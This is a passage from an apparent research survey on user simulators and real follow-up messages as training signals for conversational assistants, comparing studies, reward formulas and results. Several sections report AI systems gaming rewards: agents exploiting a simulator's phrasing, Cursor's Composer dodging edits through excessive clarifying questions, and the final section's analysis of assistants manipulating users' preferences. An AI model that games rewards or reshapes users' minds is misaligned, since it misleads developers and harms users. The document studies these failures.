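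*AUTOSIM* gives the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can make a simulator's scores more accurate, as well as its language more natural. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a small model on real search messages, which reduced the overestimate of search quality from 0.136 to 0.014, too small to distinguish from chance. They also sorted messages into new requests, refinements, feedback and clarifications. Across these types, the total variation distance between real and simulated users was 0.07 for the fine-tuned simulator and 0.34 to 0.46 for the role-playing one, depending on which model did the sorting. If the distance were 0.07 at every turn of a CollabLLM conversation, the upper limit on the simulator's error would be 2 × 0.07 × 3 = 0.42, still more than the 0.29 gap between chosen and rejected code replies.

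## How does the choice of simulated user change the trained assistant?

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated user might learn useful habits or habits that work only with that user, so we can't tell how much harm a simulator does in training just from how it differs from real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training otherwise identical assistants with different simulators and then asking people to choose between the assistants' replies.

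### Four simulators and one training method

Suh and colleagues built four simulators from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. The basic role-playing simulator writes every user message and uses CollabLLM's prompt. The second starts each conversation with a real person's first message from WildChat and role-plays the rest. The third adds a persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors. The fourth is fine-tuned on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Each simulator receives a short summary, hidden from the assistant, of what a real WildChat user wanted.

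The assistants all started as Qwen2.5-3B and talked to their simulated user for up to five exchanges. Two LLM judges then read the conversation and the user's hidden goal and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. Access to the goal meant the judges could detect when an assistant had solved a different problem from the one the user had in mind.

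For training, Suh and colleagues used GRPO. The assistant held five conversations from each starting point, and GRPO compared their scores:

advantage of a conversation = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every reply in a conversation more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If the five scores are 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.9. The best two conversations have an advantage of about 1.1, the worst two have about −1.1, and the middle one has no effect. The comparison is fair only if the five conversations are equally difficult, so all five used the same persona. Otherwise, training would have penalized the assistant for meeting an impatient user. One training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations.

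### Results on real requests

Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat. The assistant receives a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply. Three LLM judges that had no part in the training check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than the other assistant's reply, and a tie counts as half a win.

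| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

More realistic role-playing helped, but the best version closed only about half of the gap between basic role-playing and the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, and the published margins of error cover the choice of test conversations but not random variation between training runs. However, the ranking was the same when they repeated the experiment with a smaller assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

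Using a bigger model to role-play the user did not solve the problem. Role-playing simulators given personas and based on the newer Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B led to scores of 57.5% and 59.2%, no clear improvement on 57.7%. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters led to 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, although only the step to 32 billion made a statistically clear difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more of what people write.

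The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-playing also depended on the type of task. It was 10 to 13 percentage points in creative writing, editing and conversations where the assistant plays a character. There was no significant difference in maths and coding, probably because success there depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem.

### What people preferred

For the human study, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

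| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing simulator had no detectable effect on people's choices, although the data would also fit a gain or loss of a few points. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, but some found its replies too long or too literary. They liked the thorough drafts from the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points.

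These choices are immediate ratings, because participants compared the replies before knowing where either would lead. If someone preferred a finished draft to a clarifying question, the conversation continued without the question, so it could not lead to a better draft. The study may therefore understate the benefit of any training that teaches an assistant to prepare for later turns.

### High scores that don't transfer

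Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulators that were not used in its training. One of these, the "new" fine-tuned simulator, was trained on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The table shows the training judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
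|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When tested with the role-playing simulator, the two trained assistants look equally good, and both seem to have improved by 20 points. With the new simulator, they are almost 10 points apart. A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator, as Wu and colleagues did in CollabLLM's automated tests, would have missed this difference.

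The gap can also widen during a conversation. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the other with role-played users whose first messages were real. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both assistants scored worse in longer conversations, but the one trained with role-played users declined much faster. Those users had always sent clear, cooperative follow-ups, so it had little practice with vague or incomplete ones.

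Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it searches for whatever raises the reward. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, a researcher's blog post, warns that if some wording can coerce the simulated user into cooperating, training at a large enough scale will find it, even if real people wouldn't respond that way.

### Does looking ahead beat a next-turn reward?

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. It wrote single replies to real WildChat histories, and the same judges scored each reply by the same criteria. This assistant is close to the baseline that CollabLLM's human study lacked, one with equivalent training on a next-turn reward. However, the judges knew the user's hidden goal, which ordinary raters don't.

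On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of requirements, about the same as the 61.5% met by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This assistant also beat those trained with the three role-playing simulators in 57% to 63% of comparisons. However, WildBench favours it because the test has the same form as its training, and the scores can't reflect the benefit of an early question that leads to a better answer later.

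With the new fine-tuned simulator as the user, the assistant trained on single replies scored 80.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8, and the best of those trained with role-playing simulators scored 76.8. Looking ahead therefore raised the score by about 2 points with a realistic simulated user but lowered it with an unrealistic one. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the assistant trained on single replies also learned from real conversation histories instead of simulated ones. People did not compare that assistant with the others.

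### Why CollabLLM's human study had a different result

In CollabLLM's study with 201 people, an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator did better than the model it started from. The two studies used the same types of writing task and the same prompt for the simulated user, but differed in most other respects.

| | CollabLLM's study | The study with 283 people |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
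| Model playing the user in training | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| User's hidden goal | A complete target article | A short summary |
| Reward | MR for each reply | One helpfulness score for the whole conversation |
| Examples written by a stronger model | Yes, by GPT-4o | No |
| Compared with | The plain model and a prompted model | The untrained model |
| What people judged | One assistant's document and conversation, on a 10-point scale | Which of two replies was better at each turn |

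Several of these differences could explain the better result for CollabLLM. Its assistant learned partly from GPT-4o's replies, which might have improved its writing even with a poor simulator. MR looks at most two turns ahead, so errors in the simulated user's behaviour have less time to build up than in a five-exchange conversation. MR also rewards interactivity directly, unlike the reward used by Suh and colleagues.

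The ways of measuring success also favoured different assistants. CollabLLM's participants rated the finished document, so they could give credit for questions that had improved it. The side-by-side comparisons favoured whichever reply immediately looked better.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. CollabLLM's average ratings were only slightly above those of the best baseline, and the study with 283 people can't rule out a small benefit from role-playing. Suh and colleagues showed that training on simulated conversations can produce large gains in simulation that people don't notice, but they did not test MR, so their result doesn't show that CollabLLM's method fails. To find out whether the same is true of MR, a developer could train the same model with MR twice, once with a role-playing simulator and once with a fine-tuned one, and have people rate the finished work.

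### Simulators that also rate the assistant

In these experiments, one model plays the user and others judge the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) instead gives both roles to one model. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, with a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and notes on whether the reply followed instructions and whether the user will criticize or praise it. The ratings can then serve as the training reward.

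Real users rarely record such thoughts, so Naous and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them from WildChat conversations. Given each conversation up to a user's message, the model described what the user had probably thought of the assistant's previous reply. About 14% of these messages criticized the assistant, 1% praised it and the rest were neutral. The team then trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to generate both the assessment and the user's message, given the earlier conversation.

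They compared the simulators' ratings with people's on 909 conversations about maths and document writing, which Dou, Galley and colleagues had collected for *SimulatorArena*. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Simulator size | Role-playing simulator | Simulator trained to give ratings |
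|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training improved the ratings of the two smaller models, but the difference at the largest size was not statistically significant. The best correlation was only 0.40, so the simulators' rankings of which conversations went better often differed from people's.

Naous and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter simulators to train Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO in three-turn conversations. The reward was either the average rating over the three turns or a score from a separate judge, Qwen2.5-14B. They tested the assistants on WildBench. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

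| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-playing | Judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Role-playing | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned, no ratings | Judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned with ratings | Judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned with ratings | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Replacing the judge with the simulator's own ratings cut compute by 55% without making the assistant worse. The role-playing simulator saved just as much when it supplied the ratings, so the saving comes from dropping the judge rather than from training the simulator to give ratings. The assistants trained with the two simulators differed by less than 2 points. The choice of judge mattered more. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter judge, the scores fell to 32.5% for the role-playing simulator and 34.8% for the one trained to give ratings.

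These results also make the choice of simulator look less important than the earlier experiment did. When a judge supplied the reward, the fine-tuned simulator without ratings led role-playing by only 0.8 points. Suh and colleagues found a gap of 5.1 points for the same assistant when both kinds of simulator started from real first messages. The shorter conversations may explain part of the difference, because an unrealistic user has fewer turns to mislead the assistant, but the simulators and judges also differed. Naous and colleagues did not test their trained assistants with people.

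A simulator's ratings may also fail to discourage the misleading answers that hindsight ratings are meant to catch, because they are immediate. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to infer only judgments that an ordinary user could make from the reply, such as whether it answered every part of the request.

### Matching what users decide

A simulator can also write like a person but make different decisions. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service conversations in which businesses tried to get users to leave their contact details. About 51% of the real users did, compared with 6% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the same users and 80% when Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro played them.

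Even after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator on real messages from 8,040 conversations, it left its contact details in only 12% of cases. An assistant rewarded for obtaining those details would have had few successes to learn from, however well it handled the conversation.

They then trained the simulator further with reinforcement learning. It talked to a fixed assistant and earned reward for ending with the same level of interest as the real user and for reaching that level in a similar way. To compare conversations that moved at different speeds, they used dynamic time warping, which matches two sequences in order but lets a stage last longer in one than in the other. If a real user's interest ran 1, 2, 3 and the simulated user's ran 1, 1, 2, 3, the two sequences would match perfectly, but the extra turn would incur a separate penalty.

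The resulting simulator, TRACER-7B, left its details 50.5% of the time and made the same decision as the individual real user in 79% of cases, compared with at most 59% for the other models. People correctly picked the real user from a pair of conversations 49.5% of the time with TRACER and 61.8% with the version trained only on messages. Seven assistants ranked by success rate in almost the same order with TRACER as with people playing the customers.

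These results make TRACER a promising source of rewards, but Chen and colleagues have not yet trained an assistant with it. TRACER also learned only what users of one service decide about one kind of request. Developers who want to simulate users of a general assistant rarely have such a clear record of how conversations turned out.

### More varied simulated users

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to make a simulated user more varied, but it has limits. In conversational search, Zerhoudi and colleagues tried asking for short messages, repeatedly revising the prompt automatically, and giving examples of real messages. Given one real and one simulated session, a classifier would still have told them apart correctly at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

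Changing how the simulator chooses its words can help more. *LOGIGEN (2026)* describes agents that learned to exploit a simulator's predictable phrasing, for example by prompting it for extra hints. The paper compares agents trained with the simulator at a low and a high temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and tests them with both the training simulator and GPT-4.1 as the user. The predictable, low-temperature simulator produced high training rewards that hid a loss of robustness, and the paper concludes that more varied users reduce the problem.

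Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, 2026) trace assistants' failure with unfamiliar simulators to training with a simulator that keeps giving its most typical response. They tested two remedies on tasks that included persuasion and customer service. In the first, the simulator describes a range of possible responses with their probabilities and then draws one. This improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% over ordinary training. The second trains the assistant together with several simulators that also keep learning, and it improved success by up to 14%. They report a similar gain with real users, which is the most direct evidence that variety helps outside simulation.

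Developers can also train a simulator to act like a difficult user. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on real conversations, users' own reports of what they were thinking, and 13 realistic behaviours, such as hiding some requirements, changing requirements gradually, and not cooperating with clarifying questions. They then trained one agent with this simulator as the user and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both agents with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, scoring 29.5 on average against 26.1, even though its simulator was far smaller than a frontier model.

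Phan and colleagues raised the average to 31.1 by also using the simulated user's reactions as feedback. After a conversation, another model reads the user's private thought and next message and writes a short note on how the assistant could have replied better. A copy of the assistant with access to the note then reassesses each token of the original reply, and training gives that token the weight

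σ(β × (log-probability with the note − log-probability without it))

If β = 1 and the note raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the weight is 2/3. If the note lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the weight is 1/3. Training therefore strengthens the parts of the reply that still look good after the user's reaction. Like a hindsight rating, the note uses information available only after the reply, but it comes from a simulated user and covers only the next message.

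### Staying close to real conversations

A fine-tuned simulator can become unrealistic as the assistant changes during training. The simulator learned how people react to the replies in its training data, and a new assistant may lead the conversation into situations that were rare or absent there. Like Janner and colleagues, Suh and colleagues recommend short simulations that start from real data, and they suggest starting from the middle of real conversations. They have tested only a limited version, in which the user's first message was real. With role-playing, using a real first message raised the WildBench score from 53.6% to 56.6%. One drawback of starting mid-conversation is that the earlier replies come from an older assistant, so the new one would practise continuing from replies it might never have written.

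The developer can also retrain the simulator as the assistant changes. Suh and colleagues suggest periodically releasing the assistant, collecting new conversations and adding them to the simulator's training data. They didn't try this, and it would cost more than pure simulation. The idea has worked on simpler problems. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning (2026)*, an agent must cross a narrow, windy passage. A simulator trained on random movements modelled the wind there poorly, but became accurate after more training focused on that area. People's reactions are much harder to learn than wind, so this result supports the general idea more than it shows how much chatbots would benefit.

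New data won't help if the simulator's instructions still reflect the old assistant. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, show how this happens when developers label users after reading entire conversations. Suppose a shop assistant recommends a good product half the time and a bad one otherwise, and customers buy the good one 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. Half of all customers then get the label "buys". If a simulator draws this label at the start and follows it, a new assistant that always recommends the good product will still make a sale only 50% of the time in simulation, instead of the true 80%.

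Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing users by traits they had before the conversation, such as low patience, or updating their state at each turn using only what has happened so far. A simulator can also take the new assistant's policy as an input. Suh and colleagues took the goals in their experiment from summaries of entire conversations, so some may include wishes that users formed only because of what ChatGPT had said. Summarizing only the user's first message would avoid this but leave out wishes the user hadn't yet mentioned.

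### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

Testing an assistant with simulators not used in its training is cheaper than a human study and can reveal habits that work with only one simulated user. The choice of test simulators matters because many role-playing simulators behave alike. In tests by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained on role-playing with personas was within about 1 point of the best when another role-playing simulator played the user, but 6 points behind with the new fine-tuned simulator.

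An assistant should also be tested with judges that weren't used in its training. With the new fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on basic role-playing scored 12 points above the untrained one, but people had no preference between them. The judges in that test had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to write replies that those judges score highly. On WildBench, which used different judges and real messages, its advantage shrank to 2.5 points.

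## Can the later turns of real conversations replace simulation?

Once an assistant is in use, its developer can see how people react to its replies. The next message may correct the assistant, thank it, rephrase the request or report that the code crashed. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) describes an early chatbot that learned from such reactions. Crowdworkers first rated some of its replies, and it used these ratings to learn which user responses showed dissatisfaction. After that it needed no ratings, because dissatisfaction is much easier to detect in a response such as "What are you talking about?" than in the chatbot's own message.

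### What people do after a reply

Most user messages contain no verdict on the previous reply. To get labels for simulators that rate the assistant, Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify 238,636 user reactions in WildChat. It labeled 84.6% neutral, 14.2% critical and 1.3% praise. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) used a different model on a sample of 10,000 and got 82% neutral, 17% critical and 1% praise. When they read 200 of the messages themselves, about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

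A broader definition of feedback gives a higher share. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted every message in which a user tried the same request again and added feedback or clarification. Such messages made up 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat, or 36% of those that followed a reply. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. People who got a good answer early have probably left by then, so long conversations overrepresent failures.

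A user who changes the subject or leaves may have either got what they needed or given up, and Naous and colleagues note that users typically leave without giving explicit feedback. WildFeedback contains about 20,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback, yet about 6,000 of them consist of one prompt and one reply.

### How likely is a satisfied response?

A language model can estimate how likely a satisfied or dissatisfied response is, even if no user ever writes one. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) used this idea to evaluate dialogue systems. If the model gives a high probability to "I don't understand what you are saying" as the next message, the reply probably made little sense. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) turned the idea into a reward:

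reward = average log-probability of satisfied follow-ups − average log-probability of dissatisfied follow-ups

The researchers wrote 60 follow-ups, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!". Suppose the satisfied ones average −9 and the dissatisfied ones −11 after reply A, and the averages after reply B are −10 and −9. Subtracting the dissatisfied average from the satisfied one gives A a score of 2 and B a score of −1, so A becomes the preferred reply in a DPO pair.

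When Llama-3-8B estimated the probabilities, this reward picked the better of two replies 66.4% of the time, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 58% or less when using only the satisfied or only the dissatisfied follow-ups. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million preference annotations, reached 76.3%. Training Llama-3-8B on its own replies, ranked by follow-up likelihood, raised its win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 28.7% to 32.6%. Ranking the replies with ArmoRM instead raised it to 41.4%.

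Follow-up likelihood takes little compute because it doesn't require generating a continuation, but no real user takes part. It relies on an assistant model's expectations of how people react, a weakness it shares with role-playing simulators.

### Training on users' own messages

Jin and colleagues, mainly at Meta, trained a model using what real users wrote. They took WildChat messages in which users asked again and gave feedback, and had Llama-3.1-8B revise the earlier reply using that feedback. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored lower than the original reply. They then used DPO to train Llama to prefer the revision to the original, given the conversation and a summary of the user's preferences.

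They had replaced ChatGPT's replies in the conversations with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. The user's complaint was therefore about a ChatGPT reply that isn't in the training pair, and it may not fit the Llama reply that replaced it.

Training raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT from 32.5% to 52.0%, as judged by OpenAI's o3 on conversations from 100 users. But a control model trained on new replies written without the feedback reached 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained. Filtering mattered more than feedback, since the gain shrank to 2.5 points when Jin and colleagues kept the feedback but dropped the quality filters. Ten people who compared replies chose the trained model's over the original model's 72.6% of the time.

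*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also builds preference pairs, but uses the real reply that left the user dissatisfied as the rejected one. The model being trained writes the preferred reply from a prompt that includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. The method doesn't check that the new reply is better. Even so, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on WildBench from 55.1 to 58.3. A comparison method whose preferred replies were real ones that had satisfied users lowered the score to 44.0, perhaps because those replies came from older models.

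Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need no second reply. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the reply that came before it:

credit for a token = log-probability with the next message − log-probability without it

In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The objection makes the words after "YES" less likely. If a word's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its credit is about −2.1, and training makes the word rarer. When the next message is unrelated to the reply, the credits stay close to zero, so such messages do little harm. Phan and colleagues' notes on simulated users work in a similar way.

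Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback and on the same number from randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Conversations selected for feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |

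The gains were small and almost disappeared without the selection. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about 1 on the hard prompts. Training it only to imitate the logged replies halved its AlpacaEval 2 score, so the 8-point gain must have come from the users' messages.

Peng and colleagues use users' real follow-up messages to train a reward model, which can then score replies that no user has received. A language model sorted the follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Dropping the neutral ones left about 186,000 replies with labels from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probabilities that a reply's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, then adds all three to 1 to get the score. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6.

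The model correctly ranked 69.7% of difficult pairs designed to test whether style or length skews a reward model's scores, while the best of eight conventional reward models ranked 62.8% correctly. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, well below the best conventional model's 95.1%. One weakness is that the labels count relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction, although confused users ask them too.

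### Does it help to know what the user objected to?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the content of complaints can make training worse. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite WildChat replies that users had complained about, using either the complaint or only the original request, and trained Vicuna-7B on each set of rewrites. Using the complaints raised Vicuna's score on the short questions of MT-Bench from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on the harder WildBench from 28.0 to 23.4. For Mistral-7B, the WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

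In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the judges for findings like these. They planted errors in good replies, such as a wrong name or a reversed condition, and had models revise the replies with and without a message explaining the problem. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the message and 86.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the message. It preferred the corrected reply in just 54.6% of the 205 cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with the message.

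With real complaints, the judge preferred the corrected reply in only 34% of such cases. This figure is less reliable, because the automatic check for whether a revision had solved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations. Still, the experiment with planted errors suggests that filtering revisions with a reward model, as Jin and colleagues do, may discard genuine corrections.

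Don-Yehiya and colleagues also estimate that only 47.9% of real complaints would apply to everyone who made the same request. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, and a model that learned from this message might start giving everyone vegan recipes. A better lesson might be to ask about diet first, but the log doesn't show how the user would have responded to that question. CollabLLM can test the question on a simulated user. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses follow-ups to personalize replies, warns that a follow-up may move the task forward or reflect a change of goal rather than correct the reply.

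### Only one reply has a known future

A log records only what followed the reply the user received, so all the training methods above need a model to write a better reply, score other replies or reassess the original words. The alternative is an experiment that gives different users different replies.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes live training at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. The team collects users' responses to the current version of the Composer model, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. The whole cycle takes about five hours. They chose this approach because simulating the person who directs a coding model is harder than simulating the computer. In a test that gave users different versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and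 dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

Detecting such a small improvement takes a lot of data. If 14.2% of follow-ups were critical, as in WildChat, a developer would need roughly 95,000 follow-ups for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.13% reduction. Companies with many users can collect enough to compare whole versions of an assistant, but not to compare two replies to the same long conversation, because the same one rarely happens twice.

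Real users didn't prevent Composer from exploiting its reward either. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its editing rate fell until the team changed the reward. Training on conversations with real users can therefore teach an assistant to ask too many questions, as training with simulated users can.

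### Satisfied users and unfair complaints

The next message can reveal a misleading answer only if the user has already noticed the problem. When someone runs the assistant's code and pastes in the error, for example, that message works much like a hindsight rating. But the customer who believes the false claim about 8K has no reason to complain before the television arrives, and may never return to the conversation.

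Praise can also reward bad behavior. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused. Complaints can be equally misleading when the assistant was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of their data. These corrections raised the share of test pairs in which their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe or manipulative behavior.

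### Outcomes that the world settles

*Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026, avoids users' opinions altogether by training a model on events that have since been decided. The model receives news articles published before a certain date and estimates the probability that something will happen, such as a company completing a takeover. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then uses later articles to establish whether it did. If the forecast was p, the reward is

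log(p) if the event happened, log(1 − p) if it didn't

A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The model gets the highest average score by forecasting the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 90% scores −0.76.

After training on 5,120 questions, Qwen3-32B made better forecasts on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.211. The gap between Qwen3-32B's stated confidence and how often events happened fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

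Forecasting is the clearest case of a judge that has more information than the model did. The judge can read later articles that the researchers withheld from the model, and it never sees the forecast, so persuasive wording can't influence it. It only determines what happened, and the scoring formula accounts for luck. This avoids the outcome bias that can affect a judge of advice.

Forecasts also avoid the problem of having only one known future. A forecast made in training doesn't change the event, so once the outcome is known, the formula can score every forecast the model might have made. Advice usually does change what happens. If a user takes a job because the assistant recommended it, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had turned it down. Training on new events would also mean waiting days or weeks for an answer, and the researchers discarded questions that the later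 articles couldn't settle with confidence. The method could still train an assistant on the factual predictions within its advice, such as how long a visa application will take.

### Which errors remain?

Real follow-ups affect the five sources of simulation error differently.

| Source of error | Effect of using real follow-ups |
|---|---|
| A simulated user unlike real ones | Removed for the reply the user received, but a model still has to supply or score any alternative |
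| Too few samples | Worse, because each reply has only one continuation and nobody can rerun it |
| Too short a window | Remains, because most methods use only the next message and none covers what happens after the chat |
| A faulty judge | Remains, because a model usually has to interpret what the user wrote |
| An assistant that changes during training | Worse with old conversations, but nearly removed by live training |

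Real conversations also show only how the users in that dataset react. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations, and a bank's customers or a clinic's patients may react differently.

Developers can also use real follow-ups to check a simulator. They give the simulator a real conversation up to and including the chatbot's reply, have it respond as the user, and compare the resulting score with the score based on the user's real response. If the logs contain enough replies of a particular kind, such as clarifying questions, this comparison would show whether the simulator systematically overrates them.

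## Does rewarding later consequences encourage a model to influence the user?

A future-aware reward depends on what the user does after a reply, so an assistant can raise it either by serving the user well or by changing the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks for fast food anyway. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than holding her to her plan. Alice ends up content, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

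Simulation error makes a reward inaccurate, but influencing the user can raise the reward even when the simulation is perfect, so more realistic simulated users and more continuations per reply don't solve this problem.

### When does changing a user's mind pay?

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person's preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ, and the reward for an action can depend on θ.

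In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns +100. If showing him nothing earns 0, the total for n turns of conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This comes to −100 for one turn, 0 for two and 100 for three. A system that looks one turn ahead leaves Bob alone, and one that looks three or more turns ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that can cause a single, irreversible change in a person. If the highest achievable average reward per turn is greater after the change than without it, causing the change becomes the best strategy once the system looks far enough ahead.

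Scoring a reply only by the next turn can also encourage a model to influence the user. Clickbait earns an immediate click but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will favor clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer window can remove the incentive for clickbait while creating an incentive for another kind of influence.

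Since no horizon solves the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count when a person changes. Every rule either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. The table shows four of the rules and the training method closest to each.

| Whose preferences count | Closest training method | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each turn | Averaging a simulated user's ratings over the conversation | It pays to make the user easier to please |
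| The user's at the end | Hindsight ratings | Approval counts in full even if the assistant talked the user into it |
| The user's at the start | Scoring against CollabLLM's hidden goal | The user can't change their mind for good reasons |
| Those of every state of mind the user could reach | None | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

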